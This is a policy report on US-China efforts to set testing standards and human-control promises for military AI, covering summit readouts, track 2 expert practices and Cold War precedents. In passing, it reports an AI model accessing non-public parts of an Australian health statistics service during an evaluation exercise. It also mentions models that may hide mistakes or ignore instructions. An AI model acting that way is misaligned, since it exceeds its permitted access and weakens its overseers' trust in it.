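The United States has said that states should test their military AI for its defined uses, but China has not publicly accepted anything as specific outside the talks on autonomous weapons. An American programme manager who wants to shorten the vehicle finder's trials can correctly say that China has made no equivalent promise.

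China has a treaty obligation to review the legality of new weapons, while the United States does so under a policy it could change. But China's obligation does little to reassure its rivals, because China discloses so little about how it conducts the reviews. The Lieber Institute article also criticizes other major powers for sharing little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

The United States has also moved closer to China's position since 2025. American officials say China's promise does not show how much testing a system will get. Now that the United States has refused the Pathways and made cuts to its test office, a Chinese planner could say the same of the American promise.

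Anyone can read the Pentagon's testing manuals and the audits that criticise its performance, but outsiders still have little comparable material about China. In principle, this imbalance should reassure Chinese planners more than American ones. But in 2026 Chinese planners could also read about the Pentagon's push for speed, which gives them a reason to hurry if they fear an American lead.

### Whether China would accept similar terms elsewhere

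China's record, compared with those of the United States and Russia, only partly supports the more hopeful view that China avoids American texts but would accept much the same terms from another source.

| Date | Text | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed | No invitation |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration | Did not endorse | Wrote and endorsed | Did not endorse |
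| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Did not endorse | Endorsed | No invitation |
| 2025 | Resolution 80/23 on AI and nuclear weapons | Against or abstained | Against or abstained | Against or abstained |
| November 2025 | Draft resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against | Against |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| September 2026 | Experts' report on autonomous weapons | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

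Dislike of American leadership can explain only one of China's three refusals. The United States did not host the Seoul summit, and it also declined to endorse the Pathways. China had endorsed the first REAIM document, which came from the same founders, and this counts against the explanation that it regards the whole series as a Western project.

The experts' report is the best evidence that the forum matters. In February, China declined to endorse the Pathways, which asked states to conduct legal reviews. In September, it joined the consensus in the experts' report that states "must" conduct them. That report was written under a Dutch chair, so the drafters' nationality was evidently not the obstacle.

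The comparison is imperfect because the Pathways covers all military AI, while the experts' report covers only autonomous weapons. In Geneva, China could also have blocked any sentence it disliked, but it had no such veto over a summit document. It may be more willing to accept a text when it can control how far the text goes. That would help explain its preference for the convention, but it would not mean China is ready to accept stricter testing.

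China has accepted more on human control of nuclear weapons in direct talks with Washington than in the UN General Assembly. It declined the Blueprint, which included a line on such control, but two months later Xi affirmed the same principle with President Joe Biden. The following year, China did not support General Assembly resolution 80/23, though its wording may have gone further than the two leaders did. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued at the same event as Geiss that China and the United States should lead in writing the rules instead of waiting for Europe. He does not speak for the government, but his view fits China's nuclear record better than a simple preference for the UN does.

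China has not yet had to choose publicly between a specific testing rule and no rule. Because Russia objected in November, China did not have to decide whether conditions were "mature" enough for treaty negotiations. If the next two years of talks produce a draft requiring realistic trials of every autonomous weapon before use, China will find it harder to avoid choosing, unless Russia or the United States blocks the draft first.

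## US and Chinese leaders' statements on human control, 2024 and 2026

American and Chinese presidents have made promises to each other about AI that one or both governments declined to make in larger groups. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the American account, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. These promises are at least politically binding on the two rivals whose competition causes the most worry. But they concern who makes a decision, so an army could keep them without testing its AI systems.

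Neither promise comes from a text that both presidents signed. After a leaders' meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, or readout, and chooses what to put in it. A point in both readouts is therefore much better evidence of an agreement than a point in only one.

### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to "consider carefully the potential risks" of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's readout also included the nuclear commitment, so neither government can easily dismiss it as the other's interpretation.

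Biden and Xi had agreed a year earlier, at Woodside, California, that their officials should talk about AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. That summer Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, said all countries should promise to keep autonomous systems out of any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The White House had disclosed that China refused to make that promise, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Experts told the outlet that China had signalled support at the UN for human control of powerful weapons but avoided direct official statements. In September, China also declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint.

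Two months later Xi accepted the principle. This was China's first such statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step towards reducing a long-term strategic risk. Neither government explained the change. Xi may have preferred making a promise with Biden as an equal to joining one that some 60 governments had drafted without him. He also gave up little to a president with two months left in office, and he used the same meeting to criticise American export controls.

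The wording may have helped as well. The Seoul Blueprint calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. A government that wanted to use AI to detect an attack or advise its leaders on how to respond would find the Lima version much easier to accept.

There is little evidence that either military did anything differently after Lima. The United States already had a policy of keeping a human in nuclear decisions, and China publishes too little about its nuclear command for outsiders to tell whether its practice changed.

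### A false alarm with a human in charge

Suppose a state is developing an AI system that watches satellite data for missile launches. It fears that its rival will soon have a faster one, so it cuts a year of trials to four months. The shortened trials never include a large fire at a gas plant seen through thin cloud. After the state puts the system into service, it mistakes such a fire for a missile launch and reports the launch with high confidence. An officer passes the warning to the president, who has a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

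The president makes the decision, so the state has fully kept its Lima promise. But everything the president knows about the supposed attack comes from a system that nobody tested properly. The system has mistaken a fire at a gas plant for an attack, and retaliating would start a nuclear war.

A short trial can reveal little about how often the system raises false alarms. If false alarms came at random, at an average of nine a year, a four-month trial on live data would produce three on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. A four-month trial without a false alarm can therefore rule out an average of more than nine a year with 95 percent confidence, but it cannot rule out an average of five or six. A full year without one would lower the limit to three. That is still too many for a nuclear warning system, so testers would also need to run it on years of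 recorded data and on simulations of rare events.

Human control is still worth having. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He doubted the system partly because it was new and partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, which seemed an unlikely way to start a war. A machine with authority to launch might have acted on the warning.

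Petrov had to guess whether the alarm was real. An officer who knows that the system mistakes fires for launches in certain weather has a good reason to wait, but only testing can reveal that flaw. Without test results, the officer might trust every alarm because the system is usually right, or distrust every alarm because real attacks almost never happen. Testers can find out which mistake officers tend to make by running realistic drills with the system, which takes still more time.

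AI could also mislead leaders after the warning stage. Software might estimate what the rival intends, or rank the possible responses and leave out the option of waiting. The president would still make the decision, but would choose from options generated by a poorly tested program.

Conventional weapons can create nuclear danger too, even when humans on both sides make every decision. Some countries carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. If the vehicle-finding software from earlier sections marked one of these as an ordinary supply truck, an operator might approve a strike on it. The rival could conclude that the attacker was trying to destroy its nuclear forces before it could use them.

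In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) also argues that putting AI into the capabilities and decision-making of two nuclear powers creates potentially destabilising risks. She notes that China warned of strategic miscalculation in a 2021 position paper.

The Lima statement on prudent development could in principle cover all these cases, since it applies to military AI in general, and testing is the most obvious way to "consider carefully the potential risks". But the statement is even vaguer than measure I of the Political Declaration, which at least mentions testing. A government that had tested its warning system for four months could still describe its approach as prudent.

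### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi visited Washington in September, and the two met again in Shenzhen in November, with a fourth meeting due in Miami. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in one year (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026).

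Commercial AI did more than weapons to get the talks going. In the spring, the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, but later worried that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed. She thinks this gave Beijing a real incentive to support shared practices on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication, though it also wanted to deploy AI agents quickly.

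Bessent was open about the United States negotiating from a lead, saying there would probably be no discussions if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected the United States to set its own best practices and then "roll those out to the world". This approach might get American testing methods onto the agenda, but a Chinese official could reasonably see them as another set of American rules.

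Just before Xi's visit in September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Lonergan reports that American officials proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. So the officials responsible for tariffs were also working out the AI arrangements, and there is no sign that either military led the work.

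The leaders then approved two arrangements, which both governments announced. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says the countries set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the subject artificial intelligence.

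The White House said the leaders had chosen the new term together, so it is odd that China kept using the old one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which also differ slightly on timing. The White House promised another exchange "by November", and China's State Council promised one "in November".

The difference over terms might matter more if an accident happened. American officials often use "SI" in place of "AI", but it could also mean only the most powerful models. If the vehicle finder, a fairly small image-recognition program, caused an incident, Chinese officials might expect a message through the channel while American officials thought the channel was meant for something else.

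The language on human control came from China's readout of the leaders' meeting, which Lonergan quotes as affirming that "AI must be kept under human control" and saying the countries could jointly prevent misuse of the technology. This is broader than the Lima sentence because it goes beyond nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer, since a country can claim to control a system if an official can switch it off, an operator approves each action, or a minister approved its purchase.

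### What each side said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent described the result on the American television channel CNBC the next day, and his remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement very important and described it in three different ways:

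- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

If humans had to take part in any military decision that AI makes, the rule could cover a single drone choosing a single truck. A rule about major operations would not, so once a general had ordered an offensive, thousands of armed drones could pick their own targets without any further human decision. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". A person who presses a button when a screen turns red is involved, but may exercise no judgement.

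*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese account, from Xinhua. Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and it attributes the statement to Xi alone. Trump called for more cooperation in several areas, including super intelligence.

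| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudent development of military AI | Includes human control over the nuclear decision |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "SI" and an incident channel | A dialogue on "AI" and an incident channel; AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved | Xi: AI should always remain under human control; nothing on military decisions |

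Bessent may have been reporting a more specific exchange that Xinhua left out, or he may have heard Xi's general line about human control and applied it to war himself. The governments could easily settle this by publishing a shared sentence, but they do not seem to have done so, and no American fact sheet on the AI agreement appears to have followed the meeting. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had yet explained how the agreement would work.

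The Lima promise is the stronger of the two, though it covers less. Both governments put it in writing at the time, and giving a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons would clearly break it. The Shenzhen promise rests mainly on a television interview with a finance minister, who has no military command.

A change in military rules would be better evidence. If the update of Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered in June required a human to approve every major operation that uses AI, American officers would have to follow that rule regardless of what Xinhua had published. The directive already requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise human judgement over the use of force, so a loose version of the Shenzhen promise would change little.

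### Whether human control raises testing standards

These promises limit how much authority a state gives a machine, but set no standard for how well the machine must work. A badly tested system for finding vehicles would comply with everything Biden, Trump and Xi have said about human control if it had a human operator. A drone that chose its own targets might not comply, even if it had been thoroughly tested.

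The statements could still remove one source of pressure to automate nuclear decisions. A state might want to take humans out of these decisions because it fears that a rival's machines will act faster than its own leaders can. If both states believe that the other will keep a human in charge, each has less reason to automate. But they would have to trust each other, because an outsider has almost no way to see whether another country's command system includes a human approval step, and a state could add or remove the step with a software update.

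The same promise does little to reduce the pressure to field other systems early. In the gas-plant example, the military rushed its warning system to give its president more time than the rival's. A human would decide in both countries, so knowing that the rival had kept its Lima promise would not have given either military a reason to restore the missing eight months of trials.

Promising human control may make some testing look less necessary. Officials under pressure can argue that the vehicle finder needs only a short trial because a soldier will check every mark before anyone fires. American policy already requires senior review for autonomous weapons but not for weapons whose operators select the targets. That distinction is reasonable if the soldier has the time and information to catch mistakes, but dangerous if nobody has tested whether soldiers do catch them, particularly when a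 system produces hundreds of marks an hour.

Under a stricter definition of human control, a person controls a system only if they can predict what it will do and step in before it causes harm. In its guidance, the Pentagon asks testers to check much the same things. By this definition, an army could not honestly claim that humans control a system until it had tested the system together with its users. Neither the US nor China has publicly adopted this definition in its statements to the other, but either would find it hard to reject openly, which makes it a useful starting point for a conversation about testing.

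### Where testing could enter the talks

Bessent has brought up testing, but for a different kind of AI. On 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, he said he expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and for keeping human judgement in command. His speech appears in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement is the closest any public statement on the US-China talks comes to a plan for discussing test methods.

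The plan appears to concern large general-purpose models before companies release them, rather than weapons. The two overlap more than they used to, because the Department of War wants the latest models in military use within 30 days of public release. A military on that schedule would depend heavily on the company's own testing. Better tests before release could therefore improve some military systems, especially by revealing whether a model hides mistakes or ignores instructions, but they would not show whether vehicle-detection software can spot a truck in snow.

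China had not publicly confirmed this part of the agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen meeting that China's summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human authority over decisions among the dialogue's areas of work. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested that the countries could begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold them back.

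An exchange on human control could fit that description. Each side might explain how it tests whether operators notice a false alarm, without disclosing the results or the design of any system. American officials would learn whether their Chinese counterparts run such tests, which is hard to find out now. Chinese officials would learn less, because the Pentagon already publishes much of its guidance, but they could ask how closely American forces follow it.

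The incident channel could also open discussion of testing, mainly because a failure raises questions about the testing that missed it. In a commercial case in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a company training and evaluation exercise. If something similar happened to a Chinese government network, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack. A quick message through the channel could explain that it was an accident. Chinese officials would then want to know how it happened and whether the company had fixed the problem, and the answer would have to include some information about testing.

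How well the channel would work depends on details that the governments have not made public. EconoTimes reported that they had not said who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

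Even with clear criteria, each government would have to tell its main rival about its own mistakes. It would probably do so when the rival was going to notice anyway, as with a drone that had crossed a border. It has much less reason to report that its vehicle-detection software marked ambulances as targets during an exercise at home. Governments are least likely to use the channel to report these hidden failures, which reveal more about the quality of testing.

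Lonergan thinks critics should judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, by whether they reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She points out that they include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. Her standard is fair for the channel, because a state that can quickly explain an accident is safer than one that can't, even if both continue to test badly. But the channel could meet that standard without leading either country to test any system for longer.

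The two militaries' own lines of communication may suit discussions of testing better than a dialogue that grew out of trade talks. In Lima, Biden and Xi welcomed renewed contact between senior officers and theatre commanders, and meetings on safety at sea. In September 2026 the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Officers at the maritime safety meetings already discuss how to stop ships and aircraft from colliding. They could reasonably also discuss what an unmanned aircraft will do if it loses contact with its operator, and how each side has tested that behaviour.

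Political conditions make progress uncertain. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said competition had "nothing to do" with the promise on military operations. That may be true of a rule that keeps a human in charge, because such a rule constrains neither country much. Testing standards are different, because Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" and more testing can delay fielding.

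By early December, no public report had clearly confirmed that the dialogue's November round took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami, with decisions on tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce already pending. A joint sentence on military decisions would at least settle what they had agreed in Shenzhen. Sending defence officials to the next round of the dialogue and putting test methods on its agenda would probably matter more for testing.

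## Testing practices drafted by US and Chinese experts outside government

If American and Chinese officials ever discuss how to test military AI, they could start from a white paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European specialists completed in December 2024. It recommends 22 practices. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes nearly two years of discussion and revision. The specialists met in a track 2 dialogue, which, unlike track 1 talks between serving officials, brings together academics, former officials and other experts who do not speak for their governments.

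The white paper is not binding, but it covers testing in far more detail than anything the American and Chinese governments have said to each other. Experts from China and India, neither of which joined the Political Declaration, helped write it.

### From principles to a text on testing

CNAS does not name the convener or the individual experts, and it refers readers to an organisation called INHR for the full paper. It says the people at earlier meetings included computer scientists, lawyers, business people and former military, diplomatic and intelligence officials, some of them from Russia.

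The paper probably grew out of earlier talks. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation group, convened Chinese, American and other experts for two years to draft a code of conduct for military AI, with almost the same stated aim as the paper. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) appears to describe a later stage of the same talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined around 2020. The participants were then working on definitions and a voluntary code for autonomous weapons, and later moved on to testing.

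A role-playing exercise helped persuade the experts to go beyond general principles. In the exercise, a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to hit another country's aircraft and kill the pilot. The participants soon realized that nobody would believe the first country's claim that this was an accident unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. This gives a government a selfish reason to test well and to tell its rival how it tests, because its explanation is more likely to be believed if one of its drones malfunctions near a border.

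Numbers were harder to agree on. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that a Chinese official had once proposed a "75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he accepted a 25 percent risk of an accident, and he replied that it might mean one dead American. He may have been joking. The finished practices contain no figure for acceptable error.

### Practices for design and development

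The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, labels its practices A to V. The first ten cover design and development, the next five cover deployment, and the last seven cover standards, incidents and confidence-building.

Under Practice A, testers must use data from conditions as close as possible to those the system will meet in operation, ideally real-world data. An army that expects to use the vehicle finder in winter should test it on footage of the other side's trucks in snow. It may have very little, because armies get few chances to film an opponent's vehicles and the opponent hides them. The experts accept that testers may then have to add synthetic data, such as computer-generated images, but only as a supplement. Synthetic images are a weak substitute because they contain only the variations somebody thought to generate, so a finder that scores well on thousands of simulated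 trucks could still miss a real one under a wet tarpaulin.

For the same reason, Practice F requires a test plan to specify how much the testers will rely on simulation and how they will check that the simulation is realistic. They could, for example, film real trucks in a field, simulate the same scene, and see whether the finder makes the same mistakes in both.

Practice A also includes measures to assure the custody, provenance and quality of data. If nobody records who held the test images, a contractor could train the finder on them and get an excellent score that doesn't show how it would perform on new images. The Pentagon's manual has a stricter rule that testers should keep a set of data that developers never see. The experts did not include that rule, though good custody records would help show whether the training and test images had been mixed.

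Under Practice B, testers should choose methods based on how well people can understand the system's algorithms and components. If a program follows written rules, testers can read them and concentrate on cases where one rule overrides another. They cannot do this with a large image-recognition network, so they need many more trials and clear measures of performance. The practice does not specify which methods to use for which kinds of system, which leaves a hurried tester a lot of discretion.

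Several other practices fill gaps in the government texts. Practice H calls for testing how well operators can supervise a system under operational conditions. Practice J requires testing that produces the evidence lawyers need for a legal review. Practice I covers generative AI, which the Pentagon's 2024 test manual left out. Where such a model forms part of a weapon control system or supports critical decisions, testers must keep its errors within "negligible limits" and specify those limits, though the experts leave each military to decide what is negligible.

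### Practices for deployment and accidents

A system can pass its own tests but fail once it is connected to other equipment. For example, the vehicle finder might mark trucks correctly while the software that passes their positions to the artillery uses a different map grid. Practice K therefore calls for testing the whole combination, including older platforms and later updates.

Under Practice L, an army should identify and address new hazards before sending a system to a new kind of place. It should also decide in advance how it will update systems in the field and what front-line units will do. Under Practice M, red teams should attack the system and the assumptions behind it, and planners should identify catastrophic errors and ways to prevent them. Practice N covers the risk that a system that keeps learning in service may end up in a state nobody has tested.

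Under Practice S, governments would agree on standards for which serious incidents to investigate, who gets access to secret information, and how much to publish. The practice leaves open whether an investigation could go beyond the country's own jurisdiction. The former official thought neither power would let the other lead an inquiry into its military. The official wanted a more modest assurance that each country would find the cause and keep the equipment out of service until it had fixed the fault.

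Of the practices, Practice V most directly opposes corner-cutting. It recommends that, until states have more experience with military AI, they follow the precautionary principle, meaning caution, pause and review where a system's ultimate effects are unknown or disputed. This goes beyond the warning against "premature use" in China's 2021 position paper because it specifies what governments should do in the meantime. But a planner who fears a rival will regard the effects of delay as more uncertain than those of the system, and the experts do not address this problem.

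### Compared with measure I

Measure I of the Declaration calls for "appropriate and rigorous" testing of a system for its defined uses throughout its life. The experts' text is more precise in at least three places.

The first is how realistic the data is. Under Practice A, an army that tested the vehicle finder only on the manufacturer's summer images would have to explain why it had not used the winter footage in its archive.

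The timing of retests is also clearer. Practice D calls for testing before and after deployment, and again before every redeployment to a different operational environment, until the system is retired. If an army moves its drones from farmland to a coastal city, someone with access to the records can establish whether it tested them again first. That is easier to settle than whether its testing was rigorous over the whole life cycle.

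The experts also address poor results, which measure I does not clearly cover. Under practice N, a military should have performance goals for systems in service and take corrective action when they fall short. The two provisions differ less on systems that learn in the field, since measure I already calls for states to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded.

None of this would stop a government from cutting a year of trials to four months. The experts set no minimum number of trials, and Practice D allows testing after an update to be narrower or shallower than the original testing. In Practice T, the experts ask states to consider publishing the criteria they use to decide how rigorously to test safety-critical components. This might help, because a government that had published such criteria would find it harder to claim that whatever testing it had time for was appropriate.

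### The 2026 proposals

A separate track 2 dialogue has produced most of the recent joint proposals. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run it since October 2019, according to Brookings (2025).

In September 2026 the dialogue produced Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai each give their views. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises their recommendations, which appeared about two weeks before President Xi's visit to Washington. Both experts worried mainly that an AI system would malfunction or exceed its orders and that a rival would mistake this for an attack.

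An earlier paper from the same dialogue, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, says more about testing. In it, Sisson suggested ways to decide which causes of an AI crisis to tackle first. Three other participants responded: Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian of CISS.

| Proposal | Made by | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure | Sisson | Crises |
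| AI may not decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems by itself | Jiang | Crises |
| A military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | Crises |
| A shared definition of "meaningful human control" | Jiang | Crises, and possibly testing |
| An exchange of TEVV principles and work on documentation, without sharing code | Kahl | Testing |
| Advance notice of exercises with AI systems, then a report on safety lessons | Kahl | Both |
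| Logs of errors and regular reports on unexpected behaviour | Sun | Testing |

The September recommendations are almost entirely about crises. A hotline, for example, helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She thinks no one in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

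Jiang's proposed definition could matter more for testing. He worries that the two countries will use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. The dialogue has already run into this problem. Xiao and Zhu report in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two teams agreed on 25 terms but still differed over how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. The teams also built parallel American and Chinese glossaries, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

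Sun argues that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems amounts to formal approval, and that a state should be able to demonstrate real control. The obvious way to do this is a trial with operators, as Practice H of the white paper describes. If the governments took up Jiang's idea, they could use this practice, which experts from both countries have already agreed on, to make the definition more concrete.

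Chinese specialists have also proposed exchanges on testing methods elsewhere, mostly for advanced AI in general. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, reports that Xiao favoured technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted to include evaluation methods and red-teaming, provided China did not have to fit into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". This condition rules out Treasury Secretary Bessent's idea of setting American best practices and rolling them out to the world. A text that Chinese experts helped write would better meet Cai's objection.

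MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make a compatible American proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the official dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical best practices, including on reliability failures, and not become a negotiation.

### How much the experts' agreement proves

The white paper is good evidence that US and Chinese experts can produce a shared technical account of testing despite their countries' rivalry. Some Chinese specialists spent nearly two years working on the details with Americans. China's official statements on military AI are vague about testing, but that does not show that Chinese specialists think about the subject differently or refuse to discuss it.

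Agreement was easier for the experts, however, because none of them had to delay a weapon or find money for another season of trials. They also agreed on kinds of tests but left open how good the results must be, which was the question behind the argument over 75 percent. A government negotiator would face that question as soon as the other side asked what "negligible" meant.

The experts have access to officials. DefenseScoop reports that the American team met Pentagon staff before the Thailand meeting in May 2024 and planned to meet them again afterwards. In June 2026, according to CISS (2026), a Chinese delegation including Jiang and a former associate professor at China's National Defense University met Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, who briefed them on official positions and encouraged them to continue. One participant in the Thailand talks claimed that without track 2 work,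 AI would probably not have been listed among the results of the 2023 Biden-Xi meeting. This is plausible, but participants have an interest in believing that their work had an effect.

AsiaOne reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the September 2026 proposals. There is also no clear public sign that any government has adopted the 22 practices. Some later official texts resemble the practices. The 2026 REAIM document ties systems to the uses for which states have tested them, and the Geneva experts' draft on autonomous weapons calls for tests in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's directive already required realistic trials in January 2023, so governments could have taken the idea from there. Joint rules for investigating accidents, or published criteria for how much testing a system needs, would be better evidence of influence because they are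 less common in existing policy.

These talks are possible because they are informal, but that also limits what a rival can learn from them. R. David Edelman, an American participant in the Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over the results and can walk away. An American planner who reads that Chinese experts favour retesting before every redeployment therefore learns very little about whether the Chinese army will retest its drones.

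## Earlier safety agreements between military rivals

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to guard against the accidental use of their nuclear weapons. In 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea, and in 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries set up regular talks on maritime safety. The 1972 rules have the best record, probably in large part because each navy could see what the other was doing, whereas an army cannot see whether its rival has skipped a test of its military AI.

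### The 1971 promise to prevent nuclear accidents

The 1971 agreement is the closest in form to today's promises about testing. Its first article commits each country to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Measure I of the Political Declaration similarly leaves each state to decide how much testing is "appropriate". Unlike the Declaration, the 1971 agreement is legally binding. But a government that considered its own safeguards good enough could hardly break the first article, and neither side could inspect the other's safeguards.

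The two governments also promised to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear incidents. They would use the hotline between their capitals when a situation needed "prompt clarification", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

There is little public evidence that either country fitted a lock or changed a procedure because of the first article. In 1983, twelve years after the Soviet Union took on the duty to improve its safeguards, its new satellite system mistook sunlight for missiles. The agreement lasted, but it required so little that it was easy to keep in force. In 1985 the two governments signed a further understanding about it during a session of their joint arms control commission in Geneva, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*. They reaffirmed it in 1988 in an agreement on missile launches, which Russian Life (2009)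 reprinted.

Each side had a strong reason to comply even if the other did not. A government whose officer launches a missile without orders may lose cities to retaliation, so both would probably have improved their safeguards without an agreement. Testing military AI also benefits the army that does it, but the benefit is smaller, and a planner who fears a rival may think the harm from delay outweighs it.

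The United States went further than the agreement required and cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites this as an example of a country making a rival safer for its own benefit, and of how earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. RAND also warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer could make it more capable, and suggests that talks about managing risks or reporting incidents may be less risky than technical cooperation. For testing, the risk depends on the method shared. Advising a rival to keep separate test data gives away very little, but sharing a good test for spotting camouflaged trucks would help it build a better vehicle detection system.

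Promises to announce missile launches have a clearer record than promises about safeguards. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) judge in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that "modest and clearly defined" agreements between two countries to announce launches in advance have been durable and successful. A rival with radar and satellites can see a launch and knows whether it received a warning, but it cannot check the locks inside a missile base this way.

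An article in Lawfare, a US national security law publication, proposes the 1963 hotline agreement and the 1971 agreement as models for AI, partly because the United States and China could copy them without immediately reopening their dispute over chip exports. The hotline and the duty to report accidents are sensible models. Copying the first article of the 1971 agreement would add little to measure I, except that China might sign the new commitment.

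### The 1972 rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, staged mock attacks and sometimes collided. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010), a study for the US Naval War College, describes two collisions on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan in 1967. They caused only dents, but Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. The head of the Soviet navy replied that it was easy to imagine what would happen if warships started shooting whenever they collided.

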